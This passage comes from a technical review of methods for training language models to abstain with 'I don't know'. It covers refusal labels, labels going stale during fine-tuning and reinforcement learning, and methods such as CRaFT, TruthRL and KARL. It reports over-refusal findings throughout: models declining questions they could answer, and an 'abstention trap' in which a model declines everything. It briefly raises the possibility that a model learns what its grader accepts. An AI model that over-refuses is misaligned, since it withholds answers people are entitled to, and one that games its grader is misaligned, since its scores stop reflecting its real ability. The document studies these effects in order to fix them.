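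None of this settles which explanation is right for a tuned model, because Nguyen and Son both used questions that no model could answer, such as ones about invented things or with the key passage removed. Abstaining on such questions may partly reflect general caution. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about more than 60,000 made-up terms and names, and the models that abstained most on those also tended to abstain more on real ones. Running Nguyen's analysis before and after refusal-aware tuning, on questions that one model knows and another doesn't, would be a more direct test.

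### When another model's labels are good enough

Labels from another model are probably good enough when the two models can answer about the same share of the questions, were pre-trained on similar text, and only need to be sensibly cautious on average. A developer can check this by probing both models on just a few hundred questions and counting how often they agree.

Agreement between two models' labels has to be well above chance, and the chance level depends on how much the models know. Two models that each know half the questions would agree 50% of the time if their knowledge were unrelated, so 80% agreement is informative. If each knew only a tenth, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and 80% agreement would not be evidence that their knowledge is related.

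If the borrowed labels contain too many refusals, the developer can drop some to match the share the target model needs. On Cheng's figures, this might recover most of the loss. A safer compromise is to probe the target model on a sample of the questions, train a classifier to predict its results, and use the predictions to label the rest. Ashuach's results suggest that the classifier could use activations from whichever model is most convenient, with little loss for mathematics and a modest loss for facts.

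Labels borrowed from another model aren't good enough when the two models know different things. One may have a later pre-training cut-off, much more training text in a particular language or medical specialty, or many more parameters. Removing refusals can correct the overall balance, but it can't teach model B that the Han Solo film is something it doesn't know about.

They are least suitable for teaching a model to ask a stronger model for help. Asking helps only if the stronger model gets the question right and the weaker one gets it wrong. In the earlier example, B gets 500 questions wrong, and A answers 100 of those correctly. If B had learned only general difficulty, it would send A the questions that are hard for both models and get back mostly wrong answers.

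## How the labels go out of date during training

A model's own labels can stop fitting it because each training step changes it slightly. Suppose model C saw the title of the Han Solo film a few times in pre-training. The developer asks for the title ten times and gets *Solo* four times. With a cut-off of one half, the question is labelled unknown, so the model is trained to reply "I don't know".

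The developer then fine-tunes model C on thousands of other short questions, which makes it better at recalling facts in that format. If the developer paused halfway and required an answer, model C might give *Solo* seven times out of ten. The question would now count as known, but its training reply would still be "I don't know", so the rest of the training would teach the model to withhold an answer it could give.

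Zhu and colleagues call this dynamic conflict and consider it a cause of over-refusal, along with static conflict between similar questions. The model can also forget a fact it knew during probing, which leaves a "known" label on a question it now gets wrong. Which of these happens more often depends largely on the content of the training.

### Bringing out facts the model already held

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned their model on questions paired with correct answers and tested it on different questions, so it had to rely on facts from pre-training. They stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the training data. The table shows the results by SliCK category for a training set with the natural mix of categories.

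| Category of test question | Greedy answers before fine-tuning | Right after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | 14.1% |
| Unknown | never right, even when sampled | 1.8% |

After fine-tuning, the model got about one in seven of the WeaklyKnown questions right. The Unknown labels stayed much more accurate, as the model never got more than 3.2% of those questions right with any of the training sets.

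A strict cut-off is therefore more likely to produce stale labels. If one wrong answer in ten is enough for an "unknown" label, most MaybeKnown questions will get "I don't know" as their training reply, although the fine-tuned model gets about two thirds of them right. Accuracy on MaybeKnown questions also depends on which questions are used for training. It was 69.9% after training only on MaybeKnown questions and 60.1% after training only on HighlyKnown ones.

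### Adding new facts

Gekhman and colleagues also varied the share of Unknown questions in a training set of fixed size. The model learned these facts slowly. When accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. They summarise the effect with a fitted line:

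$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, and |*D*| is the size of the training set. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half should reduce accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

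The damage was far greater when every training question was Unknown. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes. The model now got 44% of these questions wrong, though it used to answer them correctly every time, so their "known" labels would have been out of date. Learning new facts also reduced accuracy on kinds of question that weren't in the training data, though by less.

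In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions. Its accuracy on other HighlyKnown questions peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When they left out the Unknown questions, accuracy ended at 96%.

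To find out why learning new facts makes a model forget old ones, researchers taught a model invented facts. Learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece led the model to make errors about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes instead of names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. The forgetting therefore seems to come from overlap between similar names rather than a lack of room for more facts.

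Kaplan and colleagues also trained the model on 15,000 examples of ordinary instructions. Its accuracy on a set of factual questions started at 82.0%. Their best training method reached 86.9%, but standard fine-tuning ended at 79.5%. A developer who probed the model at each of these three points would get three different sets of labels.

Replacing the answers to failed questions with "I don't know" avoids teaching new facts. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the training set in which half the examples were Unknown. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% both at the peak and after 50 passes through the data, so the forgetting largely disappeared. However, over the same period the share of questions it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%, and correct answers fell from about 36% to 34% of all questions.

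R-Tuning's padded replies don't have this protection. A reply such as "Solo. I am unsure." teaches the model both the title and the doubt. Once the model has learned the title, the doubt is no longer warranted.

### Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning can move the boundary further. Gao and colleagues trained two models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, with a reward of 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The table shows percentages of a separate set of test questions. Before training, a line in the prompt allowed the models to abstain.

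| Model | Right before | Right after supervised fine-tuning | Right after reinforcement learning | Declined before | Declined after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.7 | 40.0 | 56.3 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0 | 30.1 | 37.0 | 32.5 | 0.0 |

Llama gained 17.6 points. At most 6 of them can come from questions it had declined before, so the rest must come from questions it had answered wrongly. Qwen had declined nearly a third of the questions, so its whole gain could come from attempting them.

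If model C gives *Solo* in two of eight sampled answers to a training question and a different wrong title in each of the other six, rewarding the right answers makes *Solo* more likely until it is the greedy answer. It's less clear why accuracy also rises on questions the model never trained on. Gao and colleagues see this as evidence that the reward encourages the model to explore what it knows. But the same judge model graded the answers in training and in the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts.

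If the gain is real, it makes many labels out of date. The original Llama did not correctly answer 61.3% of the test questions. Training turned at least 17.6 of those percentage points into right answers, so at least about 29% of the "unknown" labels based on a single greedy answer would be wrong afterwards. The share would be higher if the trained model also got some questions wrong that it had originally answered correctly.

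### Rehearsing before writing the refusals

Zhu and colleagues designed their method, CRaFT, to find the labels that are likely to go stale before the main training begins:

1. The developer probes the starting model on every question and records its correctness and certainty.
2. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on 1,000 questions that it answers almost perfectly, with right answers only. This is *rehearsal training*, and it takes three passes.
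3. The developer probes the copy on every question and calculates the change in correctness, Δμ, which is the copy's correctness minus the original's. (The paper's printed formula subtracts the original's certainty, apparently by mistake.)
4. Among the questions with an original correctness below one half, the developer drops those whose correctness rose.
5. The least certain of the remaining failed questions get the reply "I don't know". The most certain of the known questions keep their right answers.
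6. The developer fine-tunes the original model on this set.

The rehearsal uses only well-known questions because Zhu and colleagues want to see how answering practice changes the model when it is given no new facts. This limits what the rehearsal can predict, because the real training consists mostly of refusals and the rehearsal contains nothing like them.

The paper is inconsistent about questions whose correctness stays the same. Its algorithm drops them, but the caption of one diagram implies that only questions that improved are dropped. This matters for TriviaQA because a question that the model answered wrong in all ten attempts can't get any worse. The algorithm would therefore drop all such questions, which are the clearest candidates for "I don't know".

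### How much the rehearsal changed

Zhu and colleagues tested the rehearsal on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using different numbers of questions. The table shows how many of the failed questions improved.

| Questions in the rehearsal | MMLU: 5,175 failed questions | TriviaQA: 42,457 failed questions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64% | 12% |
| 500 | 63% | not tested |
| 1,000 | 69% | 12% |
| 1,629 | 69% | not tested |
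| 3,000 | not tested | 12% |
| 8,000 | not tested | 23% |

They cite the 69% as confirmation of dynamic conflict, but a model can improve on a question without knowing the answer. On MMLU, a rise from 10% to 11% in the probability of the right option counts as an improvement, yet the correct label is still "unknown" because the probability is below one half. These counts don't show how many questions crossed that threshold.

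The 69% may not reflect better recall. Of the 8,867 MMLU questions that the model already knew, only 13% improved. Rehearsal may have made the model less sure of everything, which would spread its probabilities more evenly across the options. The right option would then gain on most failed questions and lose on most known ones, even if the model recalled no more facts. This is only a possible explanation, because the right option was already close to 100% on some known questions and had little room to rise.

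On TriviaQA, the 12% figure could be mostly sampling noise. Suppose the model gets a question right 20% of the time. If the developer probes the unchanged model twice, sampling ten answers each time, the second probe will give more right answers than the first about 39% of the time. The model's accuracy on most failed questions is probably closer to zero, where such chance rises are rarer. Noise would also explain why 200, 1,000 and 3,000 rehearsal questions gave almost the same figure. Probing the original model twice would show how much of the 12% is noise.

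The TriviaQA rehearsal for this model also used an eighth of the main run's learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change. The main run may therefore have changed more labels than the rehearsal showed.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised LLaMA3's accuracy on MMLU from 66.8% to 69.5%, so only a few more questions became known than unknown. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, so more questions must have gone from known to unknown than the other way. CRaFT doesn't check for known questions becoming unknown, and it keeps a known question in the training set even if the model's correctness on it fell during the rehearsal.

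### What CRaFT does to over-refusal

CRaFT had a higher Truthful Helpfulness Score than the plain method in all eight comparisons below, including 34.0 against 20.4 for LLaMA3 on MMLU. It usually did so by declining more questions. The first two columns of figures show the share of questions each model got right, and the last two show the share it declined.

| Model and test | Right: plain | Right: CRaFT | Declined: plain | Declined: CRaFT |
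|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 63.9 | 53.3 | 14.5 | 37.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B, ARC | 79.4 | 74.1 | 4.4 | 13.2 |
| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 45.4 | 43.5 | 41.4 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Natural Questions | 17.2 | 19.0 | 57.2 | 53.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 44.5 | 43.9 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ARC | 55.8 | 54.7 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | 41.3 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 48.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, Natural Questions | 16.2 | 15.8 | 56.2 | 61.8 |

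Zhu and colleagues conclude that CRaFT alleviates over-refusal, but most of the results in their table suggest the opposite. LLaMA3 answered 66.8% of the MMLU questions correctly before any tuning. The plain method lowered that score by 2.9 points and CRaFT lowered it by 13.5, so CRaFT almost certainly over-refused more.

CRaFT was better than the plain method at choosing which questions to decline. On MMLU, its share of right answers was 10.6 points lower and its share of wrong answers was 12.0 points lower. Declining the extra questions at random would have lost about three right answers for each wrong one avoided, because that was the plain model's ratio of right to wrong answers. CRaFT is therefore useful to a developer who wants fewer errors and accepts more refusals. To test whether it reduces over-refusal, Zhu and colleagues would have to adjust the plain method until both models declined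 the same share of questions.

Zhu and colleagues say they used 5,000 MMLU questions for training, with four refusals for every ordinary answer. That requires 4,000 failed questions, but if the rehearsal removed 3,571 of the 5,175, only 1,604 were left. In that case, the CRaFT set must have been smaller, had a lower share of refusals or repeated some questions. Any of these could affect the comparison with the plain method.

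The table shows CRaFT's Truthful Helpfulness Score when it chooses questions using only the certainty filter, only the rehearsal filter, or both.

| Model and test | Plain | Certainty only | Rehearsal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 20.4 | 27.2 | 25.0 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, ARC | 12.2 | 13.9 | 6.5 | 21.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, Natural Questions | −0.1 | −5.8 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
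| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 11.3 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ARC | 11.1 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 12.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | 19.7 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 23.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, Natural Questions | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.5 |

The rehearsal filter alone changed the score by less than 3 points in six of the eight cases. It raised the score by 4.6 points in one of the other two and lowered it by 5.7 in the other. Adding it to the certainty filter raised LLaMA3's scores by 6 to 9 points on every test, but LLaMA2's changed by between −0.9 and +2.2 points. The benefit of filtering for dynamic conflict therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

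The main results also depend on the number of rehearsal questions. On MMLU, LLaMA3 scored 27.7 with 200 questions, 28.4 with 500, 34.0 with 1,000 and 31.2 with 1,629. All four scores beat the plain method, but the main results use the best one, from 1,000 questions. On TriviaQA, LLaMA2 scored between 23.2 and 23.9 at all four sizes.

### Test labels go stale too

Zhu and colleagues object to Cheng's truthful rate because its test labels come from the starting model.

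One Llama model got 38.7% of Natural Questions right before reinforcement learning and 56.3% afterwards. If a developer then trained it to decline exactly the 43.7% it still got wrong, without changing its other answers, it would make no mistakes. But the labels made before reinforcement learning mark 61.3% of the questions as unknown, so the model would appear to decline at most 71% of its unknown questions.

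Forgetting has the opposite effect. If Gekhman's model declined exactly the HighlyKnown questions it had forgotten after 50 passes on new facts, it would appear to over-refuse on 44% of all HighlyKnown questions, although every refusal would be justified.

Labels at the extremes stay more accurate when ordinary fine-tuning stops early. In Gekhman's experiments, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was at least 95% when training stopped at the peak. After a short run, it therefore still makes sense to check whether the model refuses questions that the starting model always got right. For longer runs, the developer can make new labels by requiring the trained model to answer every test question, as the two-pass test does for the declined ones. The overall shares of right, wrong and declined answers don't depend on the labels, so they remain valid.

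### Losing abstention while the labels stay right

Later training can also make a model stop abstaining without making any label wrong. This is clearest with questions that nobody can answer, because training doesn't change the right response to them.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, taught new facts to two chat models that had abstained on unfamiliar questions. Two of the three training sets contained invented facts, and the third contained news from the first half of 2025. After training, the researchers asked the models questions with unverifiable answers, and human graders checked whether each reply acknowledged that the model didn't know. The table gives the range of results across the three training sets.

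| Training method | Llama3-8B abstained | Qwen2.5-7B abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters | 0% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 0–2% | 5–19% |
| Unfamiliar questions mixed into the training data | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

In one example, Llama3 was asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but Llama3's pre-training ended before then, and the original model replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

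SEAT freezes most of the parameters. It also replaces the subject of each training question with a fictitious one and penalises the model if its replies to the altered questions drift from the original model's. The method needs no probing. The scores in the table cover only questions that call for abstention, so they don't show whether SEAT makes a model too cautious.

The model may still have the information it needs to abstain. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained much less on questions with false premises after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Classifiers trained on the original model's activations could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions when applied to the tuned model's activations. The model's abstention also recovered substantially after only 60 training steps on refusal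 examples.

Some of that recovery may come from the model refusing more often in general. On the false-premise questions, refusal tuning raised the F1 score for abstention from 56.5 to 68.6, but the gap between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank slightly, from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points. On questions about concepts that don't exist, the F1 score rose from 35.5 to 68.3, while the gap fell from 13.8 to 8.9 points. The gap widened on another test, from 17.1 to 32.5 points, so the recovery was partly genuine.

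Reinforcement learning can have the same effect as supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu, an open model with saved versions from each stage of its training. Its abstention on questions that lacked a needed detail fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, then worsened further after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards for mathematics and following instructions.

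Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement learning could cut refusal rates by more than 80%. When unanswerable mathematics problems made up 10% of the training data, models regained much of their tendency to refuse and lost little accuracy on solvable problems.

Keeping some abstention is easier than restoring it through reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues trained Llama first with the correct-only reward, then with a reward that also credited abstention on questions it couldn't answer. The model had stopped abstaining by the end of the first stage, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward, and the abstention rate stayed at zero. Supervised examples avoid this problem because the developer writes the abstentions.

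### When to probe again

The developer should finish any training likely to change the model's knowledge before probing it for refusal labels. That includes instruction tuning, teaching new facts and reinforcement learning for right answers. If one of these has to come later, the developer should probe again. Safety tuning is harder to place, because Son and colleagues found that models kept more right answers when safety tuning came after the knowledge tuning. The developer can keep that order and test abstention again at the end.

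Instead of running a full probe, the developer can sometimes ask the new version of the model 1,000 randomly chosen training questions, with ten answers each, and count how many labels have changed. That takes 10,000 answers, about 1% of the number needed to probe the whole TriviaQA training set. If 10% of the labels have changed, the estimate will usually be within two percentage points of the true figure.

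Some labels will change through sampling noise alone, so the developer should also probe the old version of the model twice and count the labels that change. When the old and new versions are compared, only the changes beyond that count are due to training. If the model has already learned to refuse, the prompt has to require an answer.

If many labels have changed after a short run of ordinary fine-tuning, the developer can save work by probing only the questions labelled between HighlyKnown and Unknown. In Gekhman's data, the HighlyKnown and Unknown questions made up 60% of the total, and their labels rarely changed. After reinforcement learning or a long run on new facts, the developer should probe every question, because the labels may have changed even for questions the model always got right.

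The compute needed for labeling depends mostly on the type of question. Multiple-choice questions need no sampling, so CRaFT's two probes of MMLU take about 28,000 short runs of the model. Its two probes of TriviaQA require about 1.75 million sampled answers, plus the rehearsal. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million runs to label their dataset once, and repeating that after every training stage would take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning already samples several answers to each question, so developers can use those answers to produce on-policy labels with little extra compute.

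## Recomputing the labels while the model trains

On-policy labels are computed from the current model during training, so they don't go out of date. In the experiments so far, though, the order of training has mattered more than keeping the labels current.

### Learning from a group of answers

On-policy labels usually come from a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It treats each training question in four steps:

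1. The program samples a group of answers from the current model, often eight or sixteen.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting version.

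If $r_i$ is the reward for answer *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The advantages depend only on the relative differences between rewards within the group, so adding a point to every reward or doubling them all leaves the advantages unchanged. If every answer gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the question has no effect on the model.

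Suppose the model answers the Han Solo question eight times, giving *Solo* twice, a wrong title five times and "I don't know" once. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each *Solo* has an advantage of +1.73, and each of the other six replies has −0.58. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong title, which is why the correct-only reward in the previous section produced models that never abstained.

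### A fixed reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstaining therefore has the higher expected reward when the model would be right less than 50% of the time. The grader has to label each answer but not the question.

Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way on CRAG, a set of factual questions, reduced its wrong answers on Natural Questions from 49.2% to 30.9%. Its right answers hardly changed (43.9% before, 43.8% after). The model was tested without any supplied documents.

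Wei and colleagues also tried adding labels made before training. They sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if none was right. On unknown questions, abstaining earned 1 point and every other reply lost 1. With documents supplied, the score for right minus wrong answers, averaged over four tests, fell from 25.6 to 23.2 points. They suspect that the fixed labels became outdated as the model changed.

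The GRPO formula supports this. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, rewards of −1 and +1 produce the same advantages as −1 and 0, so the extra label has no effect. With this reward, a fixed label matters only once it is stale, meaning the model now gets an "unknown" question right, and then the label penalizes the right answer.

### KARL's test

Gao and colleagues replace the fixed label with one taken from the group itself. KARL samples eight answers to each question at temperature 1 and applies a simple rule:

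- If at least one answer is right, the question counts as known for this update. Right answers earn 1 point, and wrong answers and abstentions both lose 1.
- If none is right, the question counts as unknown. Abstentions earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1.

The program went through 19,200 training questions once, so each question got one label, computed just before the update that used it. The table shows how the three reward schemes handle the Han Solo group.

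| Reply | Number in the group | Correct-only reward | TruthRL | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Solo* | 2 | +1.73 | +1.60 | +1.73 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | −0.58 | +0.44 | −0.58 |
| A wrong title | 5 | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.58 |

TruthRL makes "I don't know" more likely here because wrong answers outnumber right ones, while KARL makes it less likely because the model has shown that it can produce the title.

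KARL gives the same advantages as the correct-only reward in every group that contains a right answer, and the same advantages as TruthRL in every other group. KARL and TruthRL can therefore differ only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

### The abstention trap and KARL's two stages

Gao and colleagues sampled groups of responses from Llama and Qwen before training. Among the groups that could teach the model something about abstaining, the most common type contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever it earns more than a wrong answer, however small its reward. Early training therefore mostly pushes the model to abstain more, and because all questions share the same parameters, the model also starts to abstain on questions it knows.

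With TruthRL's reward and 64 questions per update, Llama soon abstained on every question. The eight rewards in each group were then identical, so the model had nothing left to learn from. Gao and colleagues call this the *abstention trap*. With 128 or 256 questions per update, accuracy still dropped early in training, but less severely.

KARL's label can't prevent this alone, since KARL and TruthRL treat groups without a right answer identically. Gao and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages:

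1. In the *exploration* stage, half of the questions use the correct-only reward. A group of wrong answers and abstentions then has rewards of zero throughout and pushes the model in neither direction. The other half use KARL's reward, so the model doesn't forget how to abstain.
2. In the *calibration* stage, which takes the second half of the run, all questions use KARL's reward. The aim is to turn the errors that remain into abstentions.

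The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, as percentages of the test questions.

| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a prompt that allows abstaining | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Correct-only reward | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| TruthRL | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL's reward from the start | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| KARL's exploration stage for the whole run | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
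| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

KARL's reward without the exploration stage did about as well as TruthRL, with 1.1 points more right answers and 2.5 points more wrong ones. Most of the gain in right answers came from adding that stage. The paper doesn't test TruthRL with the same exploration stage, a comparison that would show what the on-policy label adds.

A longer exploration stage led to more right answers but also more wrong ones. When it took a quarter of the run, the model got 40.6% of the questions right and 18.5% wrong. When it took three quarters, the model got 43.9% right and 24.0% wrong. Gao and colleagues say KARL reduces wrong answers without sacrificing accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained model. But the same model got 56.3% right when trained with the correct-only reward, so KARL gave up many right answers to get its abstentions.

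### KARL against TruthRL

On Natural Questions, Llama's share of right answers was 7.8 percentage points higher with KARL than with TruthRL, and its share of wrong answers was 5.2 percentage points higher. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c*, KARL scores higher only when *c* is below 1.5. The last column of the table gives this limit on *c* for each test. Both methods used only Natural Questions for training. BioASQ consists of biomedical questions.

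| Model and test | TruthRL: right | TruthRL: wrong | KARL: right | KARL: wrong | KARL is better if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 34.9 | 11.5 | 42.7 | 16.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 61.4 | 6.3 | 67.9 | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Llama, BioASQ | 39.0 | 4.0 | 57.7 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 71.9 | 10.0 | 80.0 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 11.9 | 5.1 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 0.8 |
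| Qwen, TriviaQA | 39.2 | 8.6 | 51.7 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 25.2 | 7.0 | 43.0 | 21.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 83.6 | 8.2 | 87.2 | 10.5 | 1.6 |

KARL did best with Llama on subjects not covered in training, where TruthRL lost many right answers. With Qwen, KARL gave extra right answers but also nearly as many extra wrong ones, or more. KARL has the higher Rely score in every row except Qwen on ARC-Challenge. However, Rely penalises models that decline most questions, and Qwen trained with TruthRL declined 83.0% of the questions in Natural Questions.

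TruthRL also looks more cautious in this comparison than in the paper that introduced it, where Llama kept nearly all its right answers on Natural Questions but 30.9% of its responses were wrong. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, while Gao and colleagues trained on Natural Questions, so the balance between errors and refusals seems to depend heavily on the training questions.

### When the group gives the wrong label

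One right answer in eight is weak evidence that a model knows something. If a model guesses at random on a training question with four options, all eight guesses will be wrong only 10% of the time (0.75⁸). The other 90% of the time, the question counts as known and KARL penalizes abstaining on it.

The table gives the chance of a "known" label for different success rates and group sizes, assuming the answers are independent and the model never abstains.

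| How often the model is right | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 25% | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A false "known" label never rewards a wrong guess, but it makes abstaining just as bad, and a guess might be right. If seven of the eight replies are attempts, abstaining on the eighth earns more than attempting only when the model's success rate is below about 20%. A model that guesses on the four-option question is right 25% of the time, so it learns to keep guessing. A developer who wanted the model to abstain when its success rate is below 50%, or below 90% for medical questions, wouldn't get that from this rule.

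The success rate below which abstaining earns more reward also changes during training. Once a model abstains nearly every time, a group seldom contains more than one attempt, so the label depends on whether that attempt was right, and the cut-off becomes 50%, the same as TruthRL's. On a question the model would get right 35% of the time, KARL therefore encourages whichever the model already usually does, answering or abstaining. This may be why the exploration stage matters so much, since it determines whether the model usually answers or abstains when calibration begins.

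Gao and colleagues' tests partly fit this picture. With four answers per group instead of eight, Llama's right answers fell from 42.7% to 32.2%, which they attribute to questions wrongly labelled unknown. Sixteen answers did no better than eight. They also trained on easy questions that Llama got right about 90% of the time. Almost every group contained a right answer, so the model was hardly ever rewarded for abstaining. After this training, it declined 0.5% of the Natural Questions test and got 51.0% wrong. Training on hard questions, of which Llama got about 10% right, worked as well as training on the ordinary mix.

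### REIN and TIAR

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) uses the same any-correct rule with sixteen answers. It calls the resulting boundary "policy-relative", meaning that it depends on the current model, the group size and the sampling settings, and doesn't prove that a fact is missing from the parameters. In the part of the reward that uses this boundary, abstaining on a question within it loses a point, but a wrong answer loses nothing. Correctness has a separate reward with twice the weight.

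REIN also trains the model to write a short judgement of its reasoning before the final answer. In the first phase of training, the prompt includes a reminder that the model may say "I don't know". The second phase removes the reminder.

The training questions came from GSM8K, so the model learned more about the limits of its mathematical ability than about which facts it knows. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, the model with neither the abstention reward nor the judgement got 84.6% of the GSM8K test right and 15.2% wrong. With the abstention reward alone, it got 84.3% right and 9.2% wrong. The reward reduced errors by six percentage points with almost no loss of right answers, a much better tradeoff than KARL achieved on factual questions.

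To check the refusals, Huang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and counted a question as beyond the model if none was right. By this measure, 78% to 83% of the refusals on four tests were justified, and the model refused 66% to 73% of the questions beyond it. One of the tests, StrategyQA, has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would almost certainly be right at least once in 64 tries. The justified refusals there must therefore be on questions where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer or keeps declining. If the 64 answers came from the trained model, they may have counted some refusals as justified only because the model also declined to answer in the samples.

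The paper's figures need some caution because a supplementary table gives identical results for the untrained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and the untrained Llama-3.1-8B on all four tests, which is probably a copying error.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, a different team from the one behind the Refusal Index, replace the yes-or-no label with a sliding scale. They estimate the model's success rate from the attempts in the group, leaving out abstentions:

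$$\hat p = \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_w}$$

Here $n_c$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. TIAR computes the advantages with TruthRL's rewards and then adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of every abstention. This bonus is +1 if all the attempts failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all succeeded.

Adding the bonus to the reward itself would be simpler, but it would raise the group's average on hard questions and so weaken the signal for the few right answers. When Pan and colleagues tried that, accuracy fell by 0.76 points and the abstention score rose by only 0.15.

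In the Han Solo group, two of seven attempts were right, so the bonus is +0.43 and the advantage of "I don't know" rises from +0.44 to +0.87. Here TIAR pushes the model towards abstaining about twice as hard as TruthRL does, while KARL pushes it the other way. TIAR's break-even point is still 50%, because the bonus changes sign at the same point as TruthRL's advantage for abstaining.

The results don't show a clear gain. Pan and colleagues tested on AbstentionBench, where most labels are the same for every model. For Llama, TIAR had a better abstention score than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets and better accuracy on 11 of 24. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that TIAR has the best scores in five of six categories, but in the main table it is best or tied in two for Llama and three for Qwen3-8B. Each result comes from a single run on 656 training questions. A bonus weighted at 0.3 did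 worse than either no bonus or the full one, which suggests a lot of noise.

### When abstaining stops the learning

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the abstention trap follows from letting a model choose "I don't know" as a reply during training, so it may not be just an accident of early training. Their analysis covers fixed rewards like TruthRL's, where a wrong answer loses λ points.

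Let *P* be the probability that the model attempts a question and *v* the score inside the model that sets it, so that *P* rises with *v*. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt is right. In the simplest case, the push that training applies to *v* is

$$P(1-P)\,\big[\,q - \lambda(1-q) - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

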